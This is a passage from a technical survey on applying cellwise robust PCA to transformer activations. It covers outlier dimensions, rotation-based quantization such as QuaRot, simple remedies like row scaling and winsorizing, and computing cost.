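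Kaul and colleagues also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients, applies Adam's rescaling in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting update back. They combined it with softmax-1, a change to attention that lets a head's weights sum to less than one. The table gives averages over all layers of GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters.

| Change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest value, first token | Largest value, other tokens |
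|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 515 | 142 | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 1,134 | 968 |
| OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 4,285 | 433 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 318 | 262 |

This matches the earlier distinction between massive activations and outlier dimensions. Softmax-1 mainly reduces the extreme values on the first token, while OrthoAdam mainly reduces those that recur on all tokens. But the separation is not complete. In a Llama-style model, OrthoAdam alone had no effect, and the kurtosis of ordinary tokens fell from 170 to 7 only when the two were combined.

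Normalisation matters too. With OrthoAdam and softmax-1, giving each coordinate its own learned scale factor brought the kurtosis back up to 381. So Adam is probably the main cause of the preferred axes in these small models, but changing the optimiser alone may not remove them.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a similar combination at a larger scale in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using a single scale factor in each normalisation step, an extra learned matrix after the embedding, and Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, compared with 1,819 in standard models.

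According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for pretraining. These models may have weaker preferred axes, but Park and colleagues changed two things besides the optimizer, so an analyst should measure kurtosis before assuming this.

*S2D* (2026) concludes from this line of work that the extreme magnitudes are mostly by-products of optimisation. This conclusion does not contradict the earlier evidence that existing models rely on them.

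Even where the axes are special, they need not correspond to concepts. McCann (*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, 2026) compared independently trained transformers, up to the size of Pythia-70M, and found that their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. A single fitted rotation was enough to transfer steering vectors and autoencoder features from one model to another. If each coordinate stood for one concept, the models should instead differ mainly in the order and signs of their coordinates.

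Training concentrates extreme values in a few of a transformer's coordinates, which is enough to justify flagging individual cells. But unlike a flagged "width" in a table of cars, a flagged cell in a transformer's activations does not necessarily identify a concept.

### Inside the MLP

The coordinates are less arbitrary inside an MLP, between its input and output matrices, because the architecture applies a nonlinear function such as SiLU to each coordinate separately. Rotating the values before this step would change the result, and adjusting the neighbouring matrices could not generally undo the change.

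Extreme values also occur at the input to the MLP's output matrix. In *SignRot*, Gim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a token in LLaMA2-7B with a value of 1,510 in one of the 11,008 coordinates there. In each model they examined, a single coordinate dominated all the affected tokens in the first layer where such tokens appeared, and it held between 87% and 99.9% of their squared length.

These inner activations would therefore suit a cellwise method better than the residual stream does, because their columns have a fixed role in the computation and their extreme values are concentrated in single cells. But a PCA of these activations describes only one MLP's intermediate results.

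### Rotating a working model

Engineers routinely rotate the residual streams of language models so that they can store activations with as few as 4 bits each, which makes the models cheaper to run. Four bits allow only 16 different values. In the simplest schemes, the largest value in a row sets the spacing between these 16 levels, so one outlier can cause most of the others to round to zero.

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, remove the outliers by rotating the stream. Because a rotation $Q$ does not change the length of a row, it can come before or after the division in RMSNorm:

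$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(XQ)=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X)\,Q.$$

RMSNorm's scale factors depend on the axes, so the method first moves them into the weight matrices that follow. It then multiplies each matrix that writes to the stream by the rotation matrix $Q$ and each matrix that reads from it by $Q^\top$. The rotated model computes the same function and needs no extra operations for this rotation. With all weights and activations stored in 4 bits, the rotated LLaMA2-70B kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tests.

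In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of rotation on LLaMA-2 7B. Kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers before rotation and was about 3 in all layers afterwards. Across 100 random rotations, the accuracy of the 4-bit model varied by up to 13 percentage points, although the rotated models are equivalent at full precision. Rounding, like cellPCA's loss, acts on each cell separately, so the results of both depend on the coordinates.

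Other papers have since adopted rotation. *Activation Denoising* (2026) applies QuaRot's rotation by default in its main experiments, and *AdaHOP* (2026) adapts rotations to the pattern of outliers in each matrix multiplication during training.

The original and rotated models produce the same text from the same input, and ordinary PCA finds the same components in both, up to the rotation. But a cellwise method would flag outliers in the original model and few or none in the rotated one. Whether a cell is flagged therefore depends on the coordinates as well as the model, and someone who downloads a rotated model may not know that its coordinates have changed.

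Rotation works much better on outlier dimensions than on massive activations. Xiang and Zhang (*DFRot*, 2024) found that rotation reduced rounding errors for most tokens. But for the few tokens with massive activations, one common type of rotation reduced the errors only slightly and another increased them. The first type gave LLaMA2-7B a perplexity of 6.27, and the second gave 7.96. When they kept the tokens with massive activations, often fewer than one in a thousand, at 16 bits, both perplexities fell to 6.17.

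In *PrefixQuant* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), rotating the activations inside the second MLP of Llama-2-7B turned one extreme cell into an extreme row. The largest value fell from over 1,500 to about 15. But the largest values of ordinary tokens also fell, and the extreme token's maximum was still 461 times that of a typical token, compared with 4,161 times before rotation.

### One spike after a Hadamard rotation

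QuaRot's rotations use Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same absolute value. In 4,096 dimensions, each entry is $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$ or $-1/64$. A cell with a value of 100 therefore adds 100/64, or about 1.56, to half of the rotated coordinates and subtracts the same amount from the other half.

Suppose a row follows the fitted subspace apart from noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate and a spike of 100 in one of them. Before the rotation, cellPCA gives the spiking cell a weight of 0 and uses the rest of the row as usual. The spike distorts ordinary PCA through its squared length of 10,000. The rotation changes neither this length nor the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, so ordinary PCA is distorted exactly as much afterwards.

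After the rotation, each residual in the row is 1.56 or −1.56 plus noise. About 16% of the cells (some 640) exceed the flagging cutoff of 2.57, compared with 1% (about 42) in an ordinary row. The rest look normal. Before the rotation, the largest residual showed which coordinate had the spike, but now no single cell does.

CellPCA's row weight could still catch the row, so we need to compute its total deviation $t_i$, the square root of the average inner loss of its cells. Averaging the loss over the noise gives 0.47 for an ordinary row and 1.39 for the row with the spike, so $t_i$ is 0.69 and 1.18. If almost all rows have a $t_i$ near 0.69, the scale estimate that Centofanti and colleagues use gives $\hat\sigma_2\approx0.98$. The ratio for the spiking row is then

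$$\frac{t_i}{\hat\sigma_2}\approx\frac{1.18}{0.98}\approx1.20.$$

The row weight starts to fall only at 1.5, so this row keeps a weight of 1. Its cell weights average about 0.8, which reduces its influence only slightly. Larger spikes behave differently.

| Spike before rotation | Shift in each rotated cell | Cells above the cutoff | $t_i/\hat\sigma_2$ | Row weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 0.70 | 1 |
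| 100 | 1.56 | 16% | 1.20 | 1 |
| 200 | 3.13 | 71% | 1.76 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 7.81 | Nearly 100% | 1.98 | 0.73 |

The row weight begins to fall when the spike reaches about 145. Under these assumptions it never drops below 0.73, because the inner loss of each cell is bounded, which also bounds $t_i$. But for spikes above about 450, nearly every cell in the row lies more than 4 scale units from its fitted value and has a cell weight of 0, so the row drops out of the fit. This protects the subspace from an isolated spike but discards the information in the row's other 4,095 original coordinates.

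The weights in the table assume that the subspace has not already turned towards the spike, but such a turn would reduce the loss much more after the rotation. Before the rotation, leaving the spike out of the subspace adds less than 4 to the row's total inner loss. Afterwards it adds about 3,700, compared with 5,000 under a squared loss. If the spike recurs in many texts, giving it a component would therefore reduce the loss in cellPCA nearly as much as in ordinary PCA.

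By the rule from the previous section, a very large spike in one coordinate of one token in 128 can displace only components with variance below about 0.06. After the rotation, this limit rises to about 240.

Principal component pursuit has the same weakness. In the earlier example with 100,000 tokens, it assigns the spikes in one coordinate of 100 rows to the sparse part. After the rotation, the spikes fill every cell of those rows, and it assigns them to the low-rank part.

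The rotation does not affect methods that measure a row's whole distance from the subspace. In the example, an ordinary row lies about 64 from the subspace, with a standard deviation of less than 1, while the row with the spike of 100 lies about 119 away. An equivariant casewise method would detect this difference equally well before and after the rotation. MacroPCA's distance check should also exclude the row from cellPCA's starting fit, although cellPCA would then give it a row weight of 1 again.

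An analyst should flag cells in the coordinates in which the model was trained, because a rotation dilutes isolated spikes. If the model has been rotated by a known rotation, applying the inverse to the activations restores the original cells. If the rotation is unknown, the number of flagged cells per row and the row's distance from the subspace can still reveal an extreme token. Detectors that project activations onto random directions before flagging cells dilute isolated spikes in much the same way.

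## What has been tried on real activations

No published work appears to apply cellPCA, MacroPCA, DDC, wrapping or principal component pursuit to a language model's activations. The closest work fits a different cellwise method to a network's internal representations, but only after mixing the coordinates. Other researchers have used simpler remedies that rescale whole rows or cap a few columns.

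### The cellwise minimum covariance determinant

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, use one design to detect four things: text written by a language model, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), watermarks (statistical marks hidden in generated text) and adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier). They run normal examples, such as human-written answers, through a pretrained network and record one vector per example. From these vectors they estimate a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A new example with vector $z$ then gets the score

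$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $z$ lies from the mean relative to the spread of the normal examples in each direction. A high score suggests the example is not normal.

Outliers among the normal examples would distort both estimates, so Zhang and colleagues compare two robust versions. The casewise one is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which cellPCA also uses to find its directions. It keeps the subset of rows whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The cellwise MCD, which the earlier discussion of breakdown values called cellMCD, instead decides for each cell whether to keep or flag it. It minimises

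$$\sum_i\left(\ln|\Sigma_i|+q_i\ln 2\pi+\mathrm{MD}_i^2\right)+\sum_j b_j f_j.$$

Here $q_i$ is the number of cells kept in row $i$, $\Sigma_i$ is the part of the covariance matrix for those cells, and $\mathrm{MD}_i^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance computed from them alone. The first sum measures how badly a normal distribution fits the kept cells. The second adds a penalty $b_j$ for each of the $f_j$ flagged cells in column $j$, because otherwise the method could improve the fit just by flagging more cells. The method must also keep a minimum number of cells in every column, and no eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ may fall below a fixed positive number.

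The fit alternates between two steps. With the mean and covariance held fixed, it predicts each cell from the kept cells in the same row. If the prediction is $\hat z_{ij}$ and its variance is $C_{ij}$, the method keeps the cell when

$$\ln C_{ij}+\ln 2\pi+\frac{(z_{ij}-\hat z_{ij})^2}{C_{ij}}<b_j.$$

It then treats the flagged cells as missing and re-estimates the mean and covariance, allowing for the uncertainty in the missing values. Zhang and colleagues derive $b_j$ from the starting covariance matrix. If that matrix has not changed and the method has kept every other cell in the row, the logarithms cancel and the rule becomes a limit on the standardised residual. The limit is 2.576 if it is set so that 1% of normal values exceed it, as in DDC.

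Like cellPCA, the cellwise MCD uses the rest of a row to assess each cell. But it has no low-dimensional subspace or separate row weights, and it keeps or drops each cell entirely. It also estimates the whole covariance matrix, which for 4,096 coordinates has 8.4 million distinct entries. The principal directions would be the eigenvectors of that matrix, but Zhang and colleagues use the matrix only to compute distances.

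### Detection results

For generated text, Zhang and colleagues used 4,842 questions with human answers and collected answers to the same questions from five recent models. They turned each answer into a vector with RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller language model. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen generated or hallucinated text scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one; guessing gives 0.5.

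| Task | Casewise MCD | Cellwise MCD |
|---|---|---|
| Text from GPT-5.4 mini | 0.951 | 0.945 |
| Text from Gemini 3 Flash | 0.823 | 0.763 |
| Text from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.798 | 0.737 |
| Hallucinations, no reference text | 0.608 | 0.751 |
| Hallucinations, with reference text | 0.554 | 0.557 |

The casewise version is better at detecting generated text, and the cellwise version is clearly better in one of the two hallucination tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hallucinations are localised anomalies, which a cellwise method captures better. The two versions are almost tied in the other hallucination test, on 1,908 sentences from biographies, so it gives this idea little support.

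The two versions were also nearly tied at detecting watermarks. Both had an accuracy of 58% to 59% in four comparisons, while statistical tests designed for the particular watermark reached 71% to 72%. The casewise version was again ahead at telling human text from unwatermarked text by the small model OPT-1.3B, with an accuracy of 78% against 72%.

None of the text experiments compares the robust estimates with an ordinary covariance matrix, so they do not show whether robustness helped. The only such comparison is on adversarial images, against a 2018 detector that uses the ordinary covariance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the robust detectors did as well or better against two simple attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they did worse against two stronger attacks, probably because the covariance estimates became unstable. The comparison cannot isolate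 the effect of robustness, because the 2018 detector uses one covariance matrix for all classes, while Zhang and colleagues estimate a matrix for each class with a shared component.

### What the projection leaves of the cells

Estimating covariance in the network's full dimension would be slow and unstable, so Zhang and colleagues first multiply every vector by a random matrix with normally distributed entries. The result has far fewer coordinates, each a random mixture of all the original ones, so a spike in one original coordinate spreads over the whole row, as with the rotations discussed earlier. If RoBERTa-base's 768 coordinates were uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, a spike of 100 in one of them would push about half of the row's projected cells past 2.576, whatever the projected dimension.

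A flagged cell in these experiments is therefore an entry of a projected vector and does not correspond to any coordinate of the network. Ignoring individual entries helped with some detection tasks and hurt others. These results are not evidence that the method located extreme activations or preserved the principal directions.

The rows also differ from those of an activation matrix because each stands for a whole text or image instead of one token. The typical pattern of massive activations may therefore be absent. The flags affect only the estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and the detector still uses every projected cell at full weight when it scores a new example.

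The simulations in the same paper are closer to the cellwise setting, because the contamination is in the columns the method analyses. They use five groups of rows with 20 or 70 columns. With 70 columns and 25% bad cells, the joint cellwise fit had a relative error of about 0.47 in the covariance matrices of the four groups with 500 rows. Fitting cellMCD to each of these groups separately gave errors from 0.66 to 109. In the fifth group, which had 100 rows, the separate fit had an error of 0.57, lower than the joint fit's 0.73. The joint method had some advantage because its minimum number of kept cells was set from the true contamination rate. These errors are for the whole covariance matrix, and the paper does not report how far the eigenvectors rotated.

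To apply the cellwise MCD to a residual stream, an analyst could select about 50 of the original coordinates, including those with massive activations, instead of projecting. This would keep the cells intact, but the fit would describe only those coordinates and miss any structure they share with the other four thousand.

### Scaling every row to length 1

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) reports the most direct test of a simple remedy on PCA. It studies how Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, processes contradictions and paradoxes. Lee wrote 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a square circle or the sentence "This sentence is false". Each case had one standard version, three rewordings and a similar statement that made sense. Lee recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, so the activation matrix for each layer has 85 rows and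 2,560 columns.

At layer 12, the first PCA mostly measured differences in row length. PC1 explained 92.2% of the variance, and a row's position along it correlated at 0.99995 with the row's length. After Lee scaled every row to length 1 and repeated the PCA, PC1 explained 26.1%.

All 85 rows come from the last position of a prompt, so dropping the first position would have changed nothing. The result could also arise without a few rows being much more extreme than the rest. Suppose every row is a large multiple of the same vector plus smaller differences, and the row lengths average about 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 50. The variation in length then contributes 2,500 to the variance along that vector. If the other differences together have a variance of 212, PC1 explains 92%. Scaling the rows removes the variation in length, and centring then removes the shared vector. The order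 matters because centring first would leave the variation in length in place.

This case suits row scaling. If instead only a few rows are extreme, scaling reduces their influence to roughly their share of the tokens. That can still be too much when prompts are short, as in the earlier spherical PCA example.

Lee used the unscaled components only for plots, in which the four kinds of statement did not form separate clusters. Linear classifiers nevertheless distinguished sensible statements from the others at layer 12 with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 0.69, compared with 0.54 for a classifier that used only the number of tokens. Lee standardised the columns for the classifiers, so no coordinate could dominate because of its scale. Lee does not report whether the later components changed direction after row scaling, and with 85 rows their directions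 would be uncertain anyway.

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) scaled rows for independent component analysis (ICA), a related method that looks for directions along which the data are as far from normally distributed as possible. ICA first whitens the data, rescaling them along their principal directions so that the variance is 1 in every direction. Whitening uses the same covariance matrix as PCA, so extreme rows can distort ICA too.

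Liu and Han sampled one million token positions from texts of up to 1,024 tokens and fitted each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B separately. FastICA, the standard algorithm, repeatedly adjusts all the directions until they stop changing. A layer passes the strict test only if every direction settles within the allowed number of rounds, while the softer test requires only 95% of them to settle. The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed.

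| Rows | Strict test, raw | Strict test, scaled | Softer test, raw | Softer test, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Scaling increases the number of layers that pass at every sample size except 100,000, where the number stays the same. This irregular pattern suggests that extreme rows are only one reason the algorithm fails to settle. The table records only whether the algorithm settles, so the directions it settles on could still be wrong.

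Human annotators examined 150 randomly chosen components found after scaling in the three models, and found a usable description for 142. They did not do the same for unscaled activations, so the result shows that interpretable structure remains after scaling, but not that scaling made it clearer.

One of these components responds to the word "after" in GPT-2. In the sentence "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", its score at that word was −22.4, and replacing "after" with "when" changed it to −1.0. Its excess kurtosis is 298. Any robust method therefore has to allow for directions that have extremely heavy tails because they represent something specific and rare. CellPCA could treat such a pattern as a set of outliers if none of its components fits it, whereas row scaling would keep it.

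Row scaling rescales each row as a whole and discards its length, which may carry information. As with spherical PCA, it shrinks every cell in an extreme row, including the ordinary ones, and it doesn't flag the extreme cells.

### Capping the most variable columns

Winsorizing means replacing every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, used it to check two measures of how many directions a model's activations occupy. Both depend on the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix. Before division by the total number of eigenvalues, the measures are

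$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{ER}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

The participation ratio (PR) and the effective rank (ER) both equal $m$ when $m$ directions have the same variance and the others have none. If one direction holds a share $s$ of the variance, the PR cannot exceed $1/s^2$. In the middle layer of GPT-2, PC1 holds 97% of the variance, so the PR is at most 1.06.

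For the check, Chakraborty and colleagues took 2,048 token rows from 100 prompts in each of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They capped the five coordinates with the highest variance at three standard deviations and recomputed both measures. The order of the models did not change on either measure. The paper plots the participation ratios but does not list them, and it describes the curves before and after capping as indistinguishable.

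This favorable result for ordinary PCA seems to come from an easy case, because by default the paper computes both measures at the last layer, where massive activations have usually faded. The most variable coordinate held 9% of the variance on average, and the top five held 19%. In the middle layers of all eight models, both measures were at their lowest possible value, which means nearly all the variance lay along one direction. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret this as a stage at which the models compress information. But a few massive activations would produce the same measurement, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed experimentally for other models. Repeating the capping test in the middle layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

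A limit of three ordinary standard deviations is also weak because, as with scaling columns, extreme values inflate the standard deviation. Suppose one of 2,048 tokens has a value of 2,000 in a column whose other values have a standard deviation of 1. The spike raises the standard deviation to about 44, so the limit is about 133. Capping reduces the column's variance from about 1,950 to about 10, still ten times the variance without the spike. With a robust scale, the limit would be near 3.

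Capping can even have no effect. If a share $f$ of the tokens has the same spike and the other values are comparatively small, the spike lies $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ standard deviations from the mean. That is about 10 when one token in 100 has the spike, but exactly 3 when one in ten does. In a set of ten-token prompts, a cap at 3 standard deviations would therefore leave a spike on every first token unchanged.

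Winsorizing is the closest of the simple remedies to a cellwise method, since it changes single cells and keeps the rest of their rows. But it selects columns by their variance and, like any column-by-column check, misses cells that are unusual only relative to the rest of their row.

The next table compares these treatments with the two from the earlier discussion of the first component.

| Treatment | What it changes | Information lost | Measured effect |
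|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection and cellwise MCD (Zhang and colleagues) | Cells of the projected matrix | Which coordinate was extreme | Better than casewise on one hallucination test, worse on generated text |
| Unit length (Lee) | Rows | Row lengths | PC1's share falls from 92.2% to 26.1% |
| Unit length (Liu and Han) | Rows | Row lengths | Layers that pass the strict test rise from 2 to 8 at one million rows |
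| Capping (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Extreme cells in five columns | Sizes beyond the cap | Model order unchanged |
| Dropping the first position | Rows | Everything about first tokens | Removes PC1's dominance in some models only |
| Removing PC1 | One direction | Every token's position along it | More reproducible autoencoder features |

These studies record explained variance, convergence, rankings or detection accuracy, any of which could improve even if the directions of interest rotated. None of them measures the angle between the subspaces before and after treatment.

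### Computing cost

The memory and computation required may be one reason nobody seems to have tried cellPCA on activations. The largest published example of cellPCA, the series of thermal images from near Naples, has 8.2 million cells. A matrix with one million tokens and 4,096 coordinates has about 500 times as many. At 4 bytes per number, the activations take 16.4 GB, and storing a weight for every cell takes another 16.4 GB. R, the language of the package that contains DDC and MacroPCA, normally uses 8 bytes per number, which doubles both figures.

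The published timing for MacroPCA is 14 seconds for a million cells. A rough extrapolation from this assumes that the time grows in proportion to the number of cells, which may not hold for tables of a very different shape.

| Table | Cells | One table of weights | Estimated time for MacroPCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 images, 40,000 pixels | 8.2 million | 33 MB | 2 minutes |
| 4,096 tokens, 4,096 coordinates | 16.8 million | 67 MB | 4 minutes |
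| 100,000 tokens, 4,096 coordinates | 410 million | 1.6 GB | 1.6 hours |
| 1,000,000 tokens, 4,096 coordinates | 4.1 billion | 16.4 GB | 16 hours |

A sample of 100,000 tokens may often be enough to fit the model, and the analyst could then use the stored fit to screen the remaining tokens. With texts of 128 tokens, the sample would contain about 780 first tokens.

New software could also make the full calculation much faster. In each round, cellPCA solves one small regression per row and one per column. With $k$ components, the regression for row $i$ needs the matrix

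$$V^\top W_iV=\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_{ij}\,v_jv_j^\top,$$

where $v_j$ contains the $k$ loadings of coordinate $j$. For $k=30$, each product $v_jv_j^\top$ has 465 distinct entries. If the program stores these products as a table with 4,096 rows and 465 columns, it can compute the sums for all one million tokens by multiplying the weight matrix by this table. Graphics processors are very fast at such multiplications. The column regressions work the same way, with the scores in place of the loadings.

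The two multiplications take about 3.8 trillion multiply-and-add steps per round, compared with 8.4 trillion for computing an ordinary covariance matrix from the same data. A processor that sustains 10 trillion operations per second would need about a second per round, not counting the time to move data. Memory need not be a limit either, because the program can compute the weights for a few thousand rows at a time, add their contributions to the column sums, and then discard the weights.

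The cellwise MCD does not scale as well. Rows with different flagged cells need different submatrices of $\Sigma$, and factorising a submatrix with nearly 4,096 columns takes about 23 billion steps. Doing this for a million rows would take about 6,000 times as many steps as a round of cellPCA, which explains why Zhang and colleagues reduced the dimension first.

Recording the activations takes more computation than analysing them with cellPCA. Running a model with 8 billion parameters takes roughly 16 billion operations per token, or 16 quadrillion for a million tokens. Twenty rounds of cellPCA with 30 components would add about 1% to that. This excludes the starting fit from DDC and MacroPCA, whose most computationally demanding part, correlating all pairs of columns, takes about as many operations as computing one ordinary covariance matrix.
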